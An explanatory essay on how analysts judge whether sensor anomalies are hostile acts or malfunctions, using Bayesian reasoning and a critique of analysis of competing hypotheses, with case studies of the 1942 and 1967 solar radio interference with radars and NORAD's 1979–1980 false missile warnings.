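# Hostile Act or Malfunction: How Unexplained Sensor Events Are Attributed

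## What analysts must decide, and how evidence should move them

Attribution is the judgement about what or who caused an event. It becomes difficult when a sensor or control system produces an anomaly, meaning a reading or behaviour that the people responsible cannot at first explain. Military, intelligence and security staff then have to decide whether an adversary caused it. A false attribution blames an adversary for an event with a benign cause, such as a broken part or the weather. A missed attack is a hostile act that analysts mistake for a malfunction or a natural event. Reducing the risk of one error usually increases the risk of the other.

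*Pinetree Line Miscellaneous* gives a small example from the Pinetree Line, a Cold War chain of radar stations across Canada. A klystron (a tube that amplifies a transmitter's signal) arced in the equipment that carried one station's northward radio traffic. The crew switched to the spare, and it arced too. Two good tubes are unlikely to fail the same way in succession, and a man named Wilson correctly concluded that power was surging back from a badly damaged antenna. He shut the equipment down. At 7:25 p.m., while the shift was talking to Hopedale, another station, that circuit also went dead; the 60-foot antenna facing south was down.

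Wilson worked out from the symptom which part was damaged, but he could not tell what had damaged it, because either a storm or a saboteur can wreck two antennas in succession.

### Causes, and three questions about them

An anomaly can have five kinds of cause: a hostile act, an internal fault (a weld gives way), a natural event (the weight of ice buckles the antenna), an operator's mistake (a rigger slackens the wrong cable) and harmless activity by someone else (a fishing boat transmits on the station's frequency). All but the first are benign. These causes can also combine, as when high wind breaks a weak weld.

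It helps to consider each benign cause separately, because ruling one out raises the probability of a hostile act less than people tend to assume. Suppose that weather explains 60% of such outages and sabotage 0.1%. If the night was calm, the probability of sabotage rises to 0.1 parts in 40, or 0.25%. Most of the probability previously assigned to weather shifts to faults and mistakes.

Analysts also have to answer three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the signal was real, what caused it, and whether anyone intended it. When a seabed cable appears to stop carrying traffic, the monitoring equipment may have failed while the cable is fine. If the cable has parted, a ship's anchor may have cut it, and the ship's log might prove that. But the captain may have dragged the anchor deliberately or carelessly, and the cut end of the cable won't show which. The word "confirmed" causes a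 lot of confusion here. A second instrument that picks up the same object confirms that something is there, but someone further up the chain of command may take "confirmed" to mean that an attack is under way.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far should a piece of evidence move an analyst? The starting point is the base rate: how often a given cause lies behind events of this kind, before anyone considers the details of the present one. Each piece of evidence then has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that evidence is if the event was hostile than if it was benign. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs the revision of beliefs, joins the two. Write it once for the hostile explanation and once for the benign one, divide one line by the other, and the overall probability of the evidence cancels out:

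P(hostile | E) / P(benign | E) = [P(hostile) / P(benign)] × [P(E | hostile) / P(E | benign)]

In words, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio.

In an invented example, a remote radio station has 100,000 outages, of which 100 (1 in 1,000) are sabotage and 99,900 are benign. A fence alarm goes off before half of the acts of sabotage. It also goes off before 1% of the benign outages, set off by deer, gusts or bad wiring, so its likelihood ratio is 50. The alarm therefore precedes 50 acts of sabotage and 999 benign outages. When an outage follows an alarm, the probability of sabotage is 50 out of 1,049, or about 4.8%. The probability is low despite the strong indicator because benign outages outnumber sabotage 999 to 1, so 1% of them is still far more than half of the attacks.

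A camera with its own battery and wiring provides a second indicator. It records a figure at the fence in half of the sabotage cases and 1% of the others, regardless of what the alarm does. When both indicators are present, 25 cases are sabotage and about 10 are benign outages, so the probability of sabotage rises to 71%.

If another fence alarm on the same power supply replaces the camera, a voltage surge that trips one alarm will trip both. Assuming saboteurs who set off one also set off both, the same 50 and 999 cases remain and the probability stays at 4.8%. The second warning in the log therefore adds no evidence.

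This is why independent evidence matters so much, meaning evidence from a source that would not fail or be fooled for the same reason as the one already in hand. Real instruments are often only partly independent. Suppose the added alarm repeats a quarter of the old one's false alarms and responds to half of the saboteurs who tripped the old one. Given that the old alarm has already sounded, the added alarm has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the probability of sabotage rises to only 9%. An analyst who multiplies the odds by 50 out of habit gets 71% from the same two readings.

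The absence of a detection is also evidence, and it counts more when the instrument was more likely to detect an attack. If the alarm sounds and the independent camera shows an empty fence, the probability of sabotage falls from 4.8% to about 2.5%. A better camera, one that catches 95% of saboteurs, would lower it to about 0.25%.

### How probable is probable enough

A probability does not settle what to do. For that an analyst, or more often the official the analyst advises, needs a view of the costs. Call the probability that the event was hostile p, the cost of a false attribution C_false and the cost of a missed attack C_missed. Treating the event as hostile has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because that choice goes wrong only when the cause was benign. Treating it as benign has an expected cost of p × C_missed. The two are equal, and action begins to pay, at:

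p = C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a missed attack is nine times as bad as a false attribution, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. With one fence alarm, the station commander's probability of an attack is 4.8%, which is below the threshold. With the alarm and the independent camera, it is 71%, far above the threshold. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, he needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 111 to reach 10%.

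The formula assumes that no harm follows a correct decision, which is rarely true, so its inputs need some care. C_missed should include only the harm that acting would have prevented. A counter-strike, for example, may save few of the people targeted by missiles already in flight, and the deaths it would not prevent do not lower the threshold for launching it.

It also follows that each possible response to an event has its own threshold. Sending a patrol and moving traffic to another circuit take little effort and can be reversed. If leaving a saboteur unopposed is 99 times as bad as wasting a patrol, the threshold for sending one is 1%, and the fence alarm alone justifies it. A public accusation requires stronger evidence because a wrong one may provoke retaliation and will make it harder for the government to persuade anyone next time, while a government that waits a week can usually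 still make the accusation. If a wrong accusation is four times as bad as the delay, the threshold is 80%, and even the alarm and the camera together are not enough evidence. The same officials can therefore consistently take precautions against an attack and decline to say that one happened.

Even small precautions become a burden when repeated. On these figures, the patrol responds to about 20 false alarms for each saboteur at the fence, and crews may stop hurrying after enough of them. Some precautions that seem reversible are also not so in practice, because an adversary can see bombers being readied and ready its own.

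Analysts sometimes have no time to wait for better evidence, though waiting would help with most of these decisions. An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detect and report a missile attack. The US Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* describes one part of such a system, the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System. The planners expected these radars to alert the command posts at least 15 minutes before impact. Within that time, and without inspecting the antenna, staff had to judge whether the reading was real, what had caused it and what to recommend.

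### Adversaries who imitate faults, and base rates that move

The evidence so far has come from nature and machinery, with no one trying to mislead the analyst. Intelligence analysts usually can't assume this. Gustafson's *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* quotes a description of the field as one where "concealment and deception are endemic". The odds form shows how deception affects the evidence.

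Suppose tension with a rival leads analysts to put the chance of a hostile cause at 20% before they examine the failed equipment. They then find what looks like ordinary wear, as they would in 80% of benign failures. If the adversary is clumsy and only 5% of its attacks would look like wear, the likelihood ratio is 1/16 and the probability of an attack falls to about 1.5%. If the adversary is skilful and 60% of its attacks would look like wear, the ratio is 3/4 and the probability falls only to about 16%. Analysts who keep a case open when the probability of an attack is above 10% would therefore close this one only if they thought the adversary was clumsy.

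Suspicious people tend to take this argument too far. If an attack imitates wear perfectly, the bearing's innocent look has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. That look is evidence of an attack only if attacks produce it more often than real wear does. Someone who wants two other countries to quarrel can also plant signs of an attack. In either case, the useful evidence is the kind that would be hard to fake.

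Base rates are the weaker half of the calculation. Where benign alarms are common, analysts can estimate their number reasonably well from a log; NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air-defence command, could count the conferences its staff held to evaluate possible missile warnings. The rate of attacks is harder to estimate. If 3,000 anomalies have produced no known attack, a true rate of 1 in 1,000 is still barely compatible with the record (at that rate, a run of 3,000 without an attack has a probability of about 5%). Rates of 1 in 10,000 and zero are also compatible with it. Together, the alarm and the camera give a 71% probability of attack at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, but 20% at 1 in 10,000 and 96% at 1 in 100. The log also consists of earlier attributions, so every missed attack is recorded in it as a fault.

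The base rate also changes with politics. A count from ten quiet years is a poor guide to the week before a war, and analysts are right to raise the rate when a rival has both a motive and a plan. If it goes from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the probability that a hostile act caused the lone fence alarm rises from 4.8% to 34%. Raising the rate is also dangerous, because wires corrode as fast in a crisis as at any other time, and each failure now looks more likely to be hostile. Analysts who have raised the base rate because of the crisis must not then count the crisis again as evidence about the event. The rate may even depend on the analysts' own skill, since an adversary that expects to escape blame has less reason to hold back (formal models of deterrence under uncertain attribution start from this premise).

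Analysts can run the calculation over a range of base rates and see whether the decision changes. Once both indicators are taken into account, the decision about the patrol, at a 1% threshold, stays the same across the range above, but the decision about the accusation changes.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Few intelligence organisations train their analysts to work this way. What many of them teach is analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, a procedure devised by Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran. *Review of human decision-making during computer security incident analysis* (2019) describes Heuer's 1999 book as the canonical training course for intelligence analysts, and notes that the method includes asking whether someone planted the evidence to deceive. Heuer's chapter on the procedure, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls it "surprisingly effective". It has eight steps:

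1. List all the hypotheses. For the fallen antenna these would be sabotage, a structural fault, the weather, a rigger's mistake and harmless interference.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows. Work along each row and rate how consistent that item is with each hypothesis, from highly inconsistent to highly consistent.
4. Remove evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, since it cannot help to choose between them.
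5. Add up the inconsistent ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
6. Check how far the result depends on a few critical items that might be wrong or deceptive.
7. Report the conclusion, along with the relative likelihood of the alternatives.
8. Name future observations that would support or undermine the conclusion.

Much of this is sensible, and steps 1 and 4 fit well with the odds form, but step 5 does not. Heuer wanted to stop analysts from piling up support for a favourite theory, so the procedure ignores support altogether. Suppose the weather hypothesis explains four findings very well but clashes badly with a fifth, the nearest airfield's report of light wind. It scores −2. The hypothesis of an unidentified saboteur predicts none of the five in particular and clashes mildly with one, so it scores −1 and ranks first. This is awkward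 for attribution, because "a capable adversary did it" can accommodate almost any finding, and so few findings contradict it. Bayes' rule penalises such hypotheses, because an explanation that allows for every possible finding cannot give a high probability to the one that turned up.

The procedure also has no step for base rates. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the effect of that omission with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half, chosen at random, received a half-day of ACH training and used the method, while the other half worked however they liked. Everyone had to decide which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and twelve facts about him, such as the languages he spoke. From this information, the probability that he was a Conda could be calculated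 as 46%, against 31% for the next most likely tribe.

Of the analysts using ACH, 36% chose the Conda, compared with 33% of the others and the 25% expected from guessing among four tribes. Only 3 of the 25 analysts in the ACH group used the tribes' sizes at all, compared with 13 of the 25 in the untrained group. The training did improve some habits. In the ACH group, 80% considered how well each item discriminated between the tribes, compared with 32% of the others, and 60% checked whether their conclusion would survive a change of assumptions, which only one untrained analyst did. But only five analysts in the ACH group followed the rule of adding up only the inconsistent evidence. Most of the rest sensibly added up the evidence on both sides.

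A trial of this size cannot exclude a modest benefit, and its participants had on average only 14 months' experience. The task was also well defined, with every number supplied. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that does not help with a well-defined problem is unlikely to help with an ambiguous one. That seems right about the arithmetic, but less obviously right about listing hypotheses, because the task already included the list.

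Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used less certain evidence. Their 227 participants, Canadian graduates recruited online and not working analysts, judged six criminal cases from verbal statements such as "likely" and from informants of varying reliability. Each participant first assigned numbers to the words and the reliability grades, and the study compared their later judgements with what Bayes' rule implied from those numbers. The ACH group did no better than the control group on any of several tests of coherence. Both groups revised their beliefs too little, and the ACH group also changed their judgements in response to evidence that favoured neither hypothesis.

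For sensor events, the most important finding is that ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated cues as if they were independent, and did so more when the redundancy was more obvious. It comes from an earlier experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, which Karvetski and Mandel summarise. In the radio station example, these users would have counted two alarms on one power supply twice and raised their estimate from 4.8% to 71% because of a single surge.

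Results from legal decision-making are no more encouraging. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), participants preferred questions that might clear the suspect whether or not they were asked to use ACH, so there was little bias for the method to correct. Those asked to use it seem not to have applied it properly.

Defenders of structured methods can fairly answer, as Gustafson does, that intuition has well-documented faults too. They can add that accuracy is not the only aim. Heuer recommended ACH for controversial issues partly because it leaves an audit trail, so others can see what the analysts considered. This is an advantage when an attribution may lead to sanctions or worse. But the advantage depends on the conclusion following from the trail, and in the British trial, 9 of the 25 ACH users gave a final answer that did not match their own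 matrix.

*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that Heuer reduces analysis to psychology when its purpose is to produce knowledge. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) keep the focus on psychology and report in *Debiasing Training Reduces Confirmation Bias in National Risk Analysts* that training can weaken the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Such training is useful, but an analyst without the habit can still forget the base rate.

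A less drastic repair would be to keep Heuer's matrix but change what goes into the cells. The British Ministry of Defence has partly done this. Under its handbook, as Dhami and colleagues describe it, analysts ask how likely each item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. This is the right question, and asking it for two hypotheses gives both probabilities needed for a likelihood ratio. But the analysts then convert each answer to a score between 0 and 4 and add up the scores. Any probability below 10% scores 0, so a finding that would turn up in 9% of benign failures gets the same score as one that would turn up in one in 10,000, even though the case for an attack often rests entirely on that difference.

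## The Sun taken for radar jamming, 1942 and 1967

In February 1942 the staff of Britain's coastal radars failed to recognise German jamming, and two weeks later they suspected jamming when there was none. On the night of the 11th three large German warships left Brest, on the French coast, and escaped home through the English Channel. The Germans had been jamming the radars by transmitting radio noise to hide the echoes of ships and aircraft. According to *The History Column* (2025), published by the engineering society IEEE AESS, they had increased the noise slowly over several weeks so that the British would not notice. The Army Operational Research Group, a unit of scientists who worked on military problems, then took control of the coastal radars and told a young physicist, Stanley Hey, to trace the jamming.

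Hey started a "J Watch" to log every report of interference. On 26 and 27 February the reports described severe noise from a source that seemed to move. Some people suspected an airborne jammer, which was a sensible guess because the Germans had recently shown they could jam British radar. But the noise stopped at nightfall, and according to Space Academy's *The Discovery of Solar Radio Bursts* it had begun at sunrise. Hey learned from the Royal Observatory that a large group of sunspots was crossing the Sun's face, and he concluded that the noise came from the Sun.

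Sceptical colleagues objected that a hot body at the Sun's temperature gives off very little radio noise. They were right that heat could not explain the signal. Hey (1946), in *Solar Radiations in the 4–6 Metre Radio Wave-Length Band*, reported that Army sets had received about 100,000 times the power expected from a body at 6,000 kelvin. The Sun also emits radio waves in a second way, which nobody knew about at the time. So even a careful list of possible causes, of the kind Heuer recommends, would probably have omitted the true one. Wartime secrecy kept Hey from publishing until 1946.

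### How a solar burst blinds a radar

By 1967 astronomers knew solar radio bursts well, but the radars that the bursts could disrupt were now used to detect a nuclear attack. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) had three sites, at Clear in Alaska, Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Yorkshire. Each transmitted pulses at 440 MHz into the northern sky to detect echoes from missiles. An echo's power falls with the fourth power of distance, because the pulse spreads out on the way to the target and the echo spreads out on the way back. The receivers therefore had to be extremely sensitive, and they also amplified any other energy that arrived near 440 MHz.

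A solar flare supplies such energy. When twisted magnetic fields above a group of sunspots rearrange, they release a burst of radiation, from X-rays to radio waves, that reaches the Earth in about eight minutes. The radio waves are noise spread over a wide range of frequencies. In a radar receiver, they raise the background level until faint echoes can no longer be detected, as a noise jammer does.

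*The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, 2016) is the main modern account of the 1967 burst. On 23 May 1967 the Sagamore Hill radio observatory in Massachusetts measured a peak of 373,000 solar flux units (one unit is 10⁻²² watts per square metre per hertz) at 606 MHz, then the largest on record. Nobody was measuring at 440 MHz, the radar frequency, but another observatory's instrument went off the scale at 184 MHz, so the burst was enormous at frequencies both above and below the radar's. Knipp and colleagues call it "virtually certain" that 440 MHz was affected too, which seems fair.

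A burst of that size can also enter a radar that is pointing elsewhere. Every antenna has side lobes, directions outside its main beam from which it still picks up a little energy. Suppose that the flux at 440 MHz matched the peak at 606 MHz, and take a side lobe no more sensitive than an antenna that receives equally from all directions. At this wavelength (68 cm) its effective area is only 0.037 square metres, and it accepts half of the unpolarised noise that falls on it:

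½ × (3.73 × 10⁻¹⁷) × 0.037 ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts per hertz

If the receiver's own electronics add noise equivalent to 500 kelvin (a guess for equipment of that age), or about 7 × 10⁻²¹ watts per hertz, the solar noise would be 100 times greater. Under the fourth-power law, that would cut the radar's detection range for a given missile to a little under a third of its normal value. Many side lobes are less sensitive than this one, but a main beam is thousands of times more sensitive, so a radar facing the Sun would have lost far more range.

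Some of the BMEWS radars were probably facing the Sun. In late May the North Pole tilts towards the Sun, which at high latitudes stays up for most or all of the day and spends hours near the horizon, where BMEWS scanned for missiles. Knipp and colleagues calculated that all three sites had the Sun in view late in the day, Universal Time, and that Thule's radar was particularly well aligned with it.

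### What the commanders saw and what the forecasters knew

X-ray detectors on a satellite recorded three flares that day, at 18:17, 18:46 and 19:53 Universal Time, but nobody on the ground had the data in real time. Accounts differ on when the radars failed. Pratt (2017), in *Benchmarks*, places the jamming before the second flare. In CBS News' *Powerful solar storm triggered 1967 military alert*, Delores Knipp, a space physicist and former Air Force officer, says the second burst degraded the radio links of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US nuclear bombers, and the third degraded BMEWS. The later time fits the measurements better, because the third radio burst was by far the strongest.

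Jamming these radars would make sense as the first step in an attack. With all of them blinded, missiles could have been on their way without the usual 15 minutes' warning. Commanders therefore regarded full-scale jamming as a potential act of war. A hostile cause also seemed more likely because fighting in Vietnam was escalating and war in the Middle East was two weeks away.

The three failures must have looked coordinated. They were good evidence against a fault, which would rarely strike Alaska, Greenland and Yorkshire at the same time, even though NORAD had accepted a major upgrade to the system only eight days earlier. But they did not favour jamming over the Sun, because either would affect all three sites. If anything, they favoured the Sun, since a jammer at 440 MHz needs a nearly clear line to its target and an attacker would have needed several of them. Counting each blinded radar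 as separate evidence of an attack would repeat the mistake of treating two fence alarms on one power supply as independent.

The commanders needed information from outside the radar network, and NORAD had a source in its own headquarters. The Air Weather Service, which supplied the Air Force's forecasts, had opened a Solar Forecast Center in 1965 with one forecaster and one observer. The center soon moved into the command complex inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, to be near decision-makers, and began to work around the clock. It issued its first forecasting manual in April 1966. By May 1967 its network included four solar observatories in the United States, one in Greece and one in the Philippines.

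The forecasters had been following the sunspot group for days. Captain Arnold Lee Snyder, the duty forecaster, mentioned at the morning briefing on the 23rd that it might disturb communications, according to Pratt. Sacramento Peak Observatory in New Mexico then photographed the flares while Sagamore Hill recorded the radio bursts. Snyder had only telephones and a teletype to collect these observations.

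NORAD's command post asked the ordinary weather forecaster whether anything was happening on the Sun, and he passed the question to Snyder. Snyder recalls replying, "Yes, half the sun has blown away", and then giving the details more calmly. He adds that NORAD learned that all three sites were in sunlight and that the "jamming" faded as the solar emission did. His recollections appear in *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016), a press release from the American Geophysical Union (AGU), which publishes the journal in which Knipp's paper appeared.

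The observatory report was strong evidence that the Sun had caused the interference, because solar interference required a huge burst to be in progress, while a burst during Soviet jamming would have been a coincidence. Suppose that bursts of this strength last an hour and occur once in five years. The chance of finding one during any given hour is then about 1 in 44,000, so the report would favour the Sun over jamming by a factor of about 44,000. The five-year figure is invented, but the factor stays large for any reasonable figure. It also holds against a clever adversary, because nobody could predict a flare to the hour and time an attack to coincide with it.

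Even with the cause known, the radars would have missed a real attack while the noise lasted, and the commanders had to wait for the burst to end. But the report removed the reason to think an attack was more likely than it had been that morning.

### Telling the Sun from a jammer

Two tests distinguish solar noise from jamming. The first compares the direction of the interference with the position of the Sun. A jammer on the ground stays on one bearing. One on an aircraft moves, which is why movement alone misled people in 1942, but it is unlikely to follow the Sun's path across the sky or disappear at sunset. This test takes time because the Sun's bearing changes by only about 15 degrees an hour, and at Thule in late May the Sun does not set. A commander with 15 minutes can check whether the noise is strongest towards the Sun, but doesn't have time to see whether the noise follows the Sun.

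The second, faster test is whether unrelated receivers on other frequencies are affected at the same time. In 1967, observatories recorded the burst at frequencies up to 8,800 MHz, and it interfered with signals from a satellite at 137 MHz. A military force jamming the radar might cover a band around its frequency, but would have little reason to jam a telescope in Massachusetts.

A flare also weakens some signals while it adds noise to others. *Solar and Terrestrial Radio Disturbances* (*Nature*, 1947) reports that sudden rises in solar noise at wavelengths of about 5 metres coincided with fade-outs on long-distance radio circuits at about 20 metres. The flare's radiation ionises the upper atmosphere, which then absorbs the longer waves and lets the shorter ones through. On 23 May 1967, stations in the United States lost test signals at 13 and 15 MHz, and an instrument at Slough in England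 got no echoes from the ionosphere. The loss of shortwave radio pointed to a flare because it coincided with noise at higher frequencies and affected civilian circuits across the sunlit side of the Earth. Without that evidence, it could have been mistaken for another part of a Soviet attack.

### How close to war?

The American Geophysical Union's press release states that the Air Force "prepared aircraft for war" and that the forecasters' information averted a possible nuclear exchange. William DuHart, a solar observer at the forecast centre in 1967, writes in *Galaxy of Stars Honor Roll* (2025) that the United States was on the brink of nuclear war. He cites the 2016 paper, so his statement is not independent of it. Astronomy's retelling, *May 23, 1967* (2026), says the military mistook the interference for "an incoming Soviet attack", whereas Knipp and colleagues claim only that it was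 taken for jamming.

Their evidence for the military response is much weaker than their evidence about the Sun. The closest thing to an official record is a passage they quote from Citrone's *USAF Space Weather Support* (1995), which draws on Air Force documents of the early 1980s. It describes a "near incident" in which agencies outside the weather service made "uninformed decisions", but it doesn't mention bombers. The paper's evidence about bombers comes partly from online tributes to Colonel C. K. Anderson, who had commanded the forecasters' detachment and died in late 2015. The tributes credit him and his staff with information that let aircraft return to normal alert. The paper also relies on its own authors, several of whom are retired weather service officers who were present or took part in the later analysis. They are well placed to know what the forecasters did but less well placed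 to know what SAC intended, and the story reflects well on their old service.

Pratt reports that no detailed accounts exist of what each bomber base did. At least a few crews seem to have gone to their aircraft, and some may have got as far as the runway. SAC crews also practised these steps, though, in exercises that ranged from running to the aircraft to starting the engines, taxiing and, very rarely, taking off. Knipp is "pretty certain" that no aircraft launched in response, according to Gizmodo's *A Solar Flare Almost Sparked a Nuclear War in 1967*.

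The best argument that the danger was real, made by Knipp and colleagues, is that the Soviet Union might have seen a mass take-off as a provocation, and that SAC would have struggled to recall its bombers with radio links failing. They add that crews had orders to complete the mission unless clearly recalled. However, under SAC's positive-control procedure, bombers launched on warning were to turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to attack. A radio blackout would have obstructed that order too, so provoking the Soviet Union was probably a greater risk than failing to recall the bombers.

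The one witness from outside the weather service is Al Buckles, who was the emergency action controller at SAC's underground command centre near Omaha that day. National Geographic's *How Sun-Watchers Stopped World War III in 1967* gives his account. He and his colleagues conferred by telephone with NORAD and the Pentagon and settled on a natural cause after about ten minutes. Nobody called the president, and the planes stayed on the ground. Buckles supports the central story, including the apparent jamming and the use of solar data, but he makes the episode sound like a procedure that worked. In Pratt's version, commanders became confident within an hour. Both times could be right if they refer to different headquarters, but the difference could just as easily come from memories almost fifty years old.

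The suggestion that word reached President Johnson has even weaker support. It rests on Citrone's remark that NORAD's warning systems bear on decisions at "the highest levels" of government. That remark describes the systems' purpose and doesn't show who heard about the Sun on 23 May.

Knipp has been more careful than the headline writers. In her interview with CBS News, she asked, "were we on the verge or were cooler heads prevailing all along?", and said she did not know. Historians do not appear to have used SAC's records to confirm or dispute the account, and in 2017 Knipp was still hoping for more official documents. A solar burst almost certainly disrupted the radars, and some bomber crews probably went to a higher state of readiness, but for now it is a guess that anyone came close to ordering an attack.

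### The forecasting service after 1967

The institutional effects are easier to document. Within months the Air Weather Service set up a section to forecast ionospheric conditions, and in late 1968 it proposed a Space Environment Support System for the whole Defense Department. Citrone credits the 1967 incident with showing the need for the system, although the military's growing use of satellites would have created much of that need anyway. The centre moved in 1973 to Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, where it had more computing power. The Air Force's solar radio stations later began monitoring eight fixed frequencies, including 410 and 610 MHz, on either side of the old BMEWS frequency.

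Such a service gives radar crews independent evidence, because jamming a missile-warning radar doesn't affect solar telescopes. Crews needed that evidence again on 15 July 2002, when Air Force forecasters at a newly activated centre issued their first event-level warning to a military space operations group after a strong flare. A radar site confirmed that it had "painted multiple inbounds", meaning that its screens had shown several approaching objects. Knipp and colleagues attribute these false targets, which looked like an attack, to radio interference from the Sun. In 1967 solar noise had instead hidden anything that might have been in the sky.

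## False missile warnings from NORAD's own computers, 1979 and 1980

In 1967 the Sun jammed the radars themselves. The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 came instead from the computers that processed warning data and passed it to commanders. The satellites and radars were working normally and detected no attack.

### From the sensors to the command posts

The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate the false alerts. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes how the warning system worked. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch, and radars then picked up the missile in flight. The PAVE PAWS radar would detect missiles from submarines within minutes. The BMEWS radar would detect intercontinental missiles, which fly for about 30 minutes, several minutes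 later. Heat and radar echoes are different physical effects, so the two kinds of sensor gave largely independent evidence.

Four command posts used the data: NORAD in Colorado, SAC near Omaha, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate center at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. The satellites and PAVE PAWS sent their data directly to all four. The other sensors, including BMEWS, reported only to NORAD, which analysed everything and sent the results to the other three. An officer at SAC could therefore compare what NORAD's computers sent with the data coming directly from some of the sensors. This comparison mattered because having two independent sensors does not protect against a fault that occurs after a computer has combined their data.

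When the data were ambiguous or threatening, the posts conferred at one of three levels:

- In a missile display conference, duty officers evaluated the data until NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat to North America.
- A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began steps to help forces survive an attack.
- A missile attack conference would bring in the president. Nobody had ever convened one.

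### A simulated attack on the live display

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning displays. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a 2020 posting by the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. At least ten fighters took off, and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, took off without him.

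Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion and says that software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow transferred to the regular display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could replicate the failure.

Defense secretary Harold Brown described the false alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) by William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites no launches. The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives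 eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that there was no attack, so the two figures may refer to different decisions.

Accounts of the military response also conflict. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had increased their alert. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that crews controlling Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, which could have happened without a formal change of alert. But *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says that bomber crews were also sent to their planes, and Kimball (Arms Control Association, 2019) says that the bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown's report is better evidence than retellings decades later because it was classified and written within two weeks of the event, although he had an interest in reassuring the president.

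Brown also wrote that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more cases the following March. On 5 March, a computer at a PAVE PAWS site that was not yet operational treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March, an operator in Australia, following a mistaken instruction, put a switch in the wrong position and sent out test data as real. Staff recognised both errors at once. For the second test, they had briefed every user 72 hours ahead and kept a voice line open, and no forces reacted.

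### Random 2s, May and June 1980

The next false warnings had a different source. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts so they could check that the circuits were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. In the small computer that prepared them, a 46-cent integrated circuit apparently failed and began replacing some zeros with 2s, so that "000" might become "002" or "200". The errors varied at random between command posts and between types of missile.

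NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false numbers. NORAD also had no display of the data it was sending out, so its staff could see that there was no attack but not why their colleagues elsewhere thought there might be one.

According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the first burst of false warnings came on 28 May. The display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and at almost the same time the display at the alternate center showed 9,000. Nobody took alert action, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

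The longer alarm of 3 June began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. The sequence below is a reconstruction from that memo, the senators' report and a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*. Their clock times differ slightly, so the minutes are approximate and count from SAC's first false display.

| Minute | What happened on 3 June |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. SAC calls NORAD, which has no indication of a launch. |
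| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines. |
| 2 to 6 | SAC's display clears. Crews shut down their engines but stay aboard. |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles, with BMEWS as the supposed source. |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles. |
| 14 | The Pentagon duty officer convenes a missile display conference. Soon afterwards 220 missiles appear, all marked as having already hit. |
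| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false. |
| 24 | The duty officer convenes a threat assessment conference. |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
| 29 | NORAD gives its formal "no". |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends. |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert. |

The president's airborne command post also taxied into position for take-off. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later, a senior officer held it there because the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens.

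NORAD then installed software to catch the error and returned its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault. It recurred at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, and the software failed to stop it. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate center's showed 2,020. SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD gave its formal "no" after three and a half minutes, and the missile display conference ended shortly afterwards. False numbers kept appearing for about another ten minutes, and SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false numbers appeared.

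The chip's role is less certain than most retellings suggest. Ford Aerospace's engineers concluded that it was to blame, and several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as the reason. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again under test. Random 2s also explain displays of 200 and 2,020 but not displays of 6 or 9,000. The false data appeared only on displays fed by that part of the system, which is good evidence that the fault was there but does not identify the exact failure.

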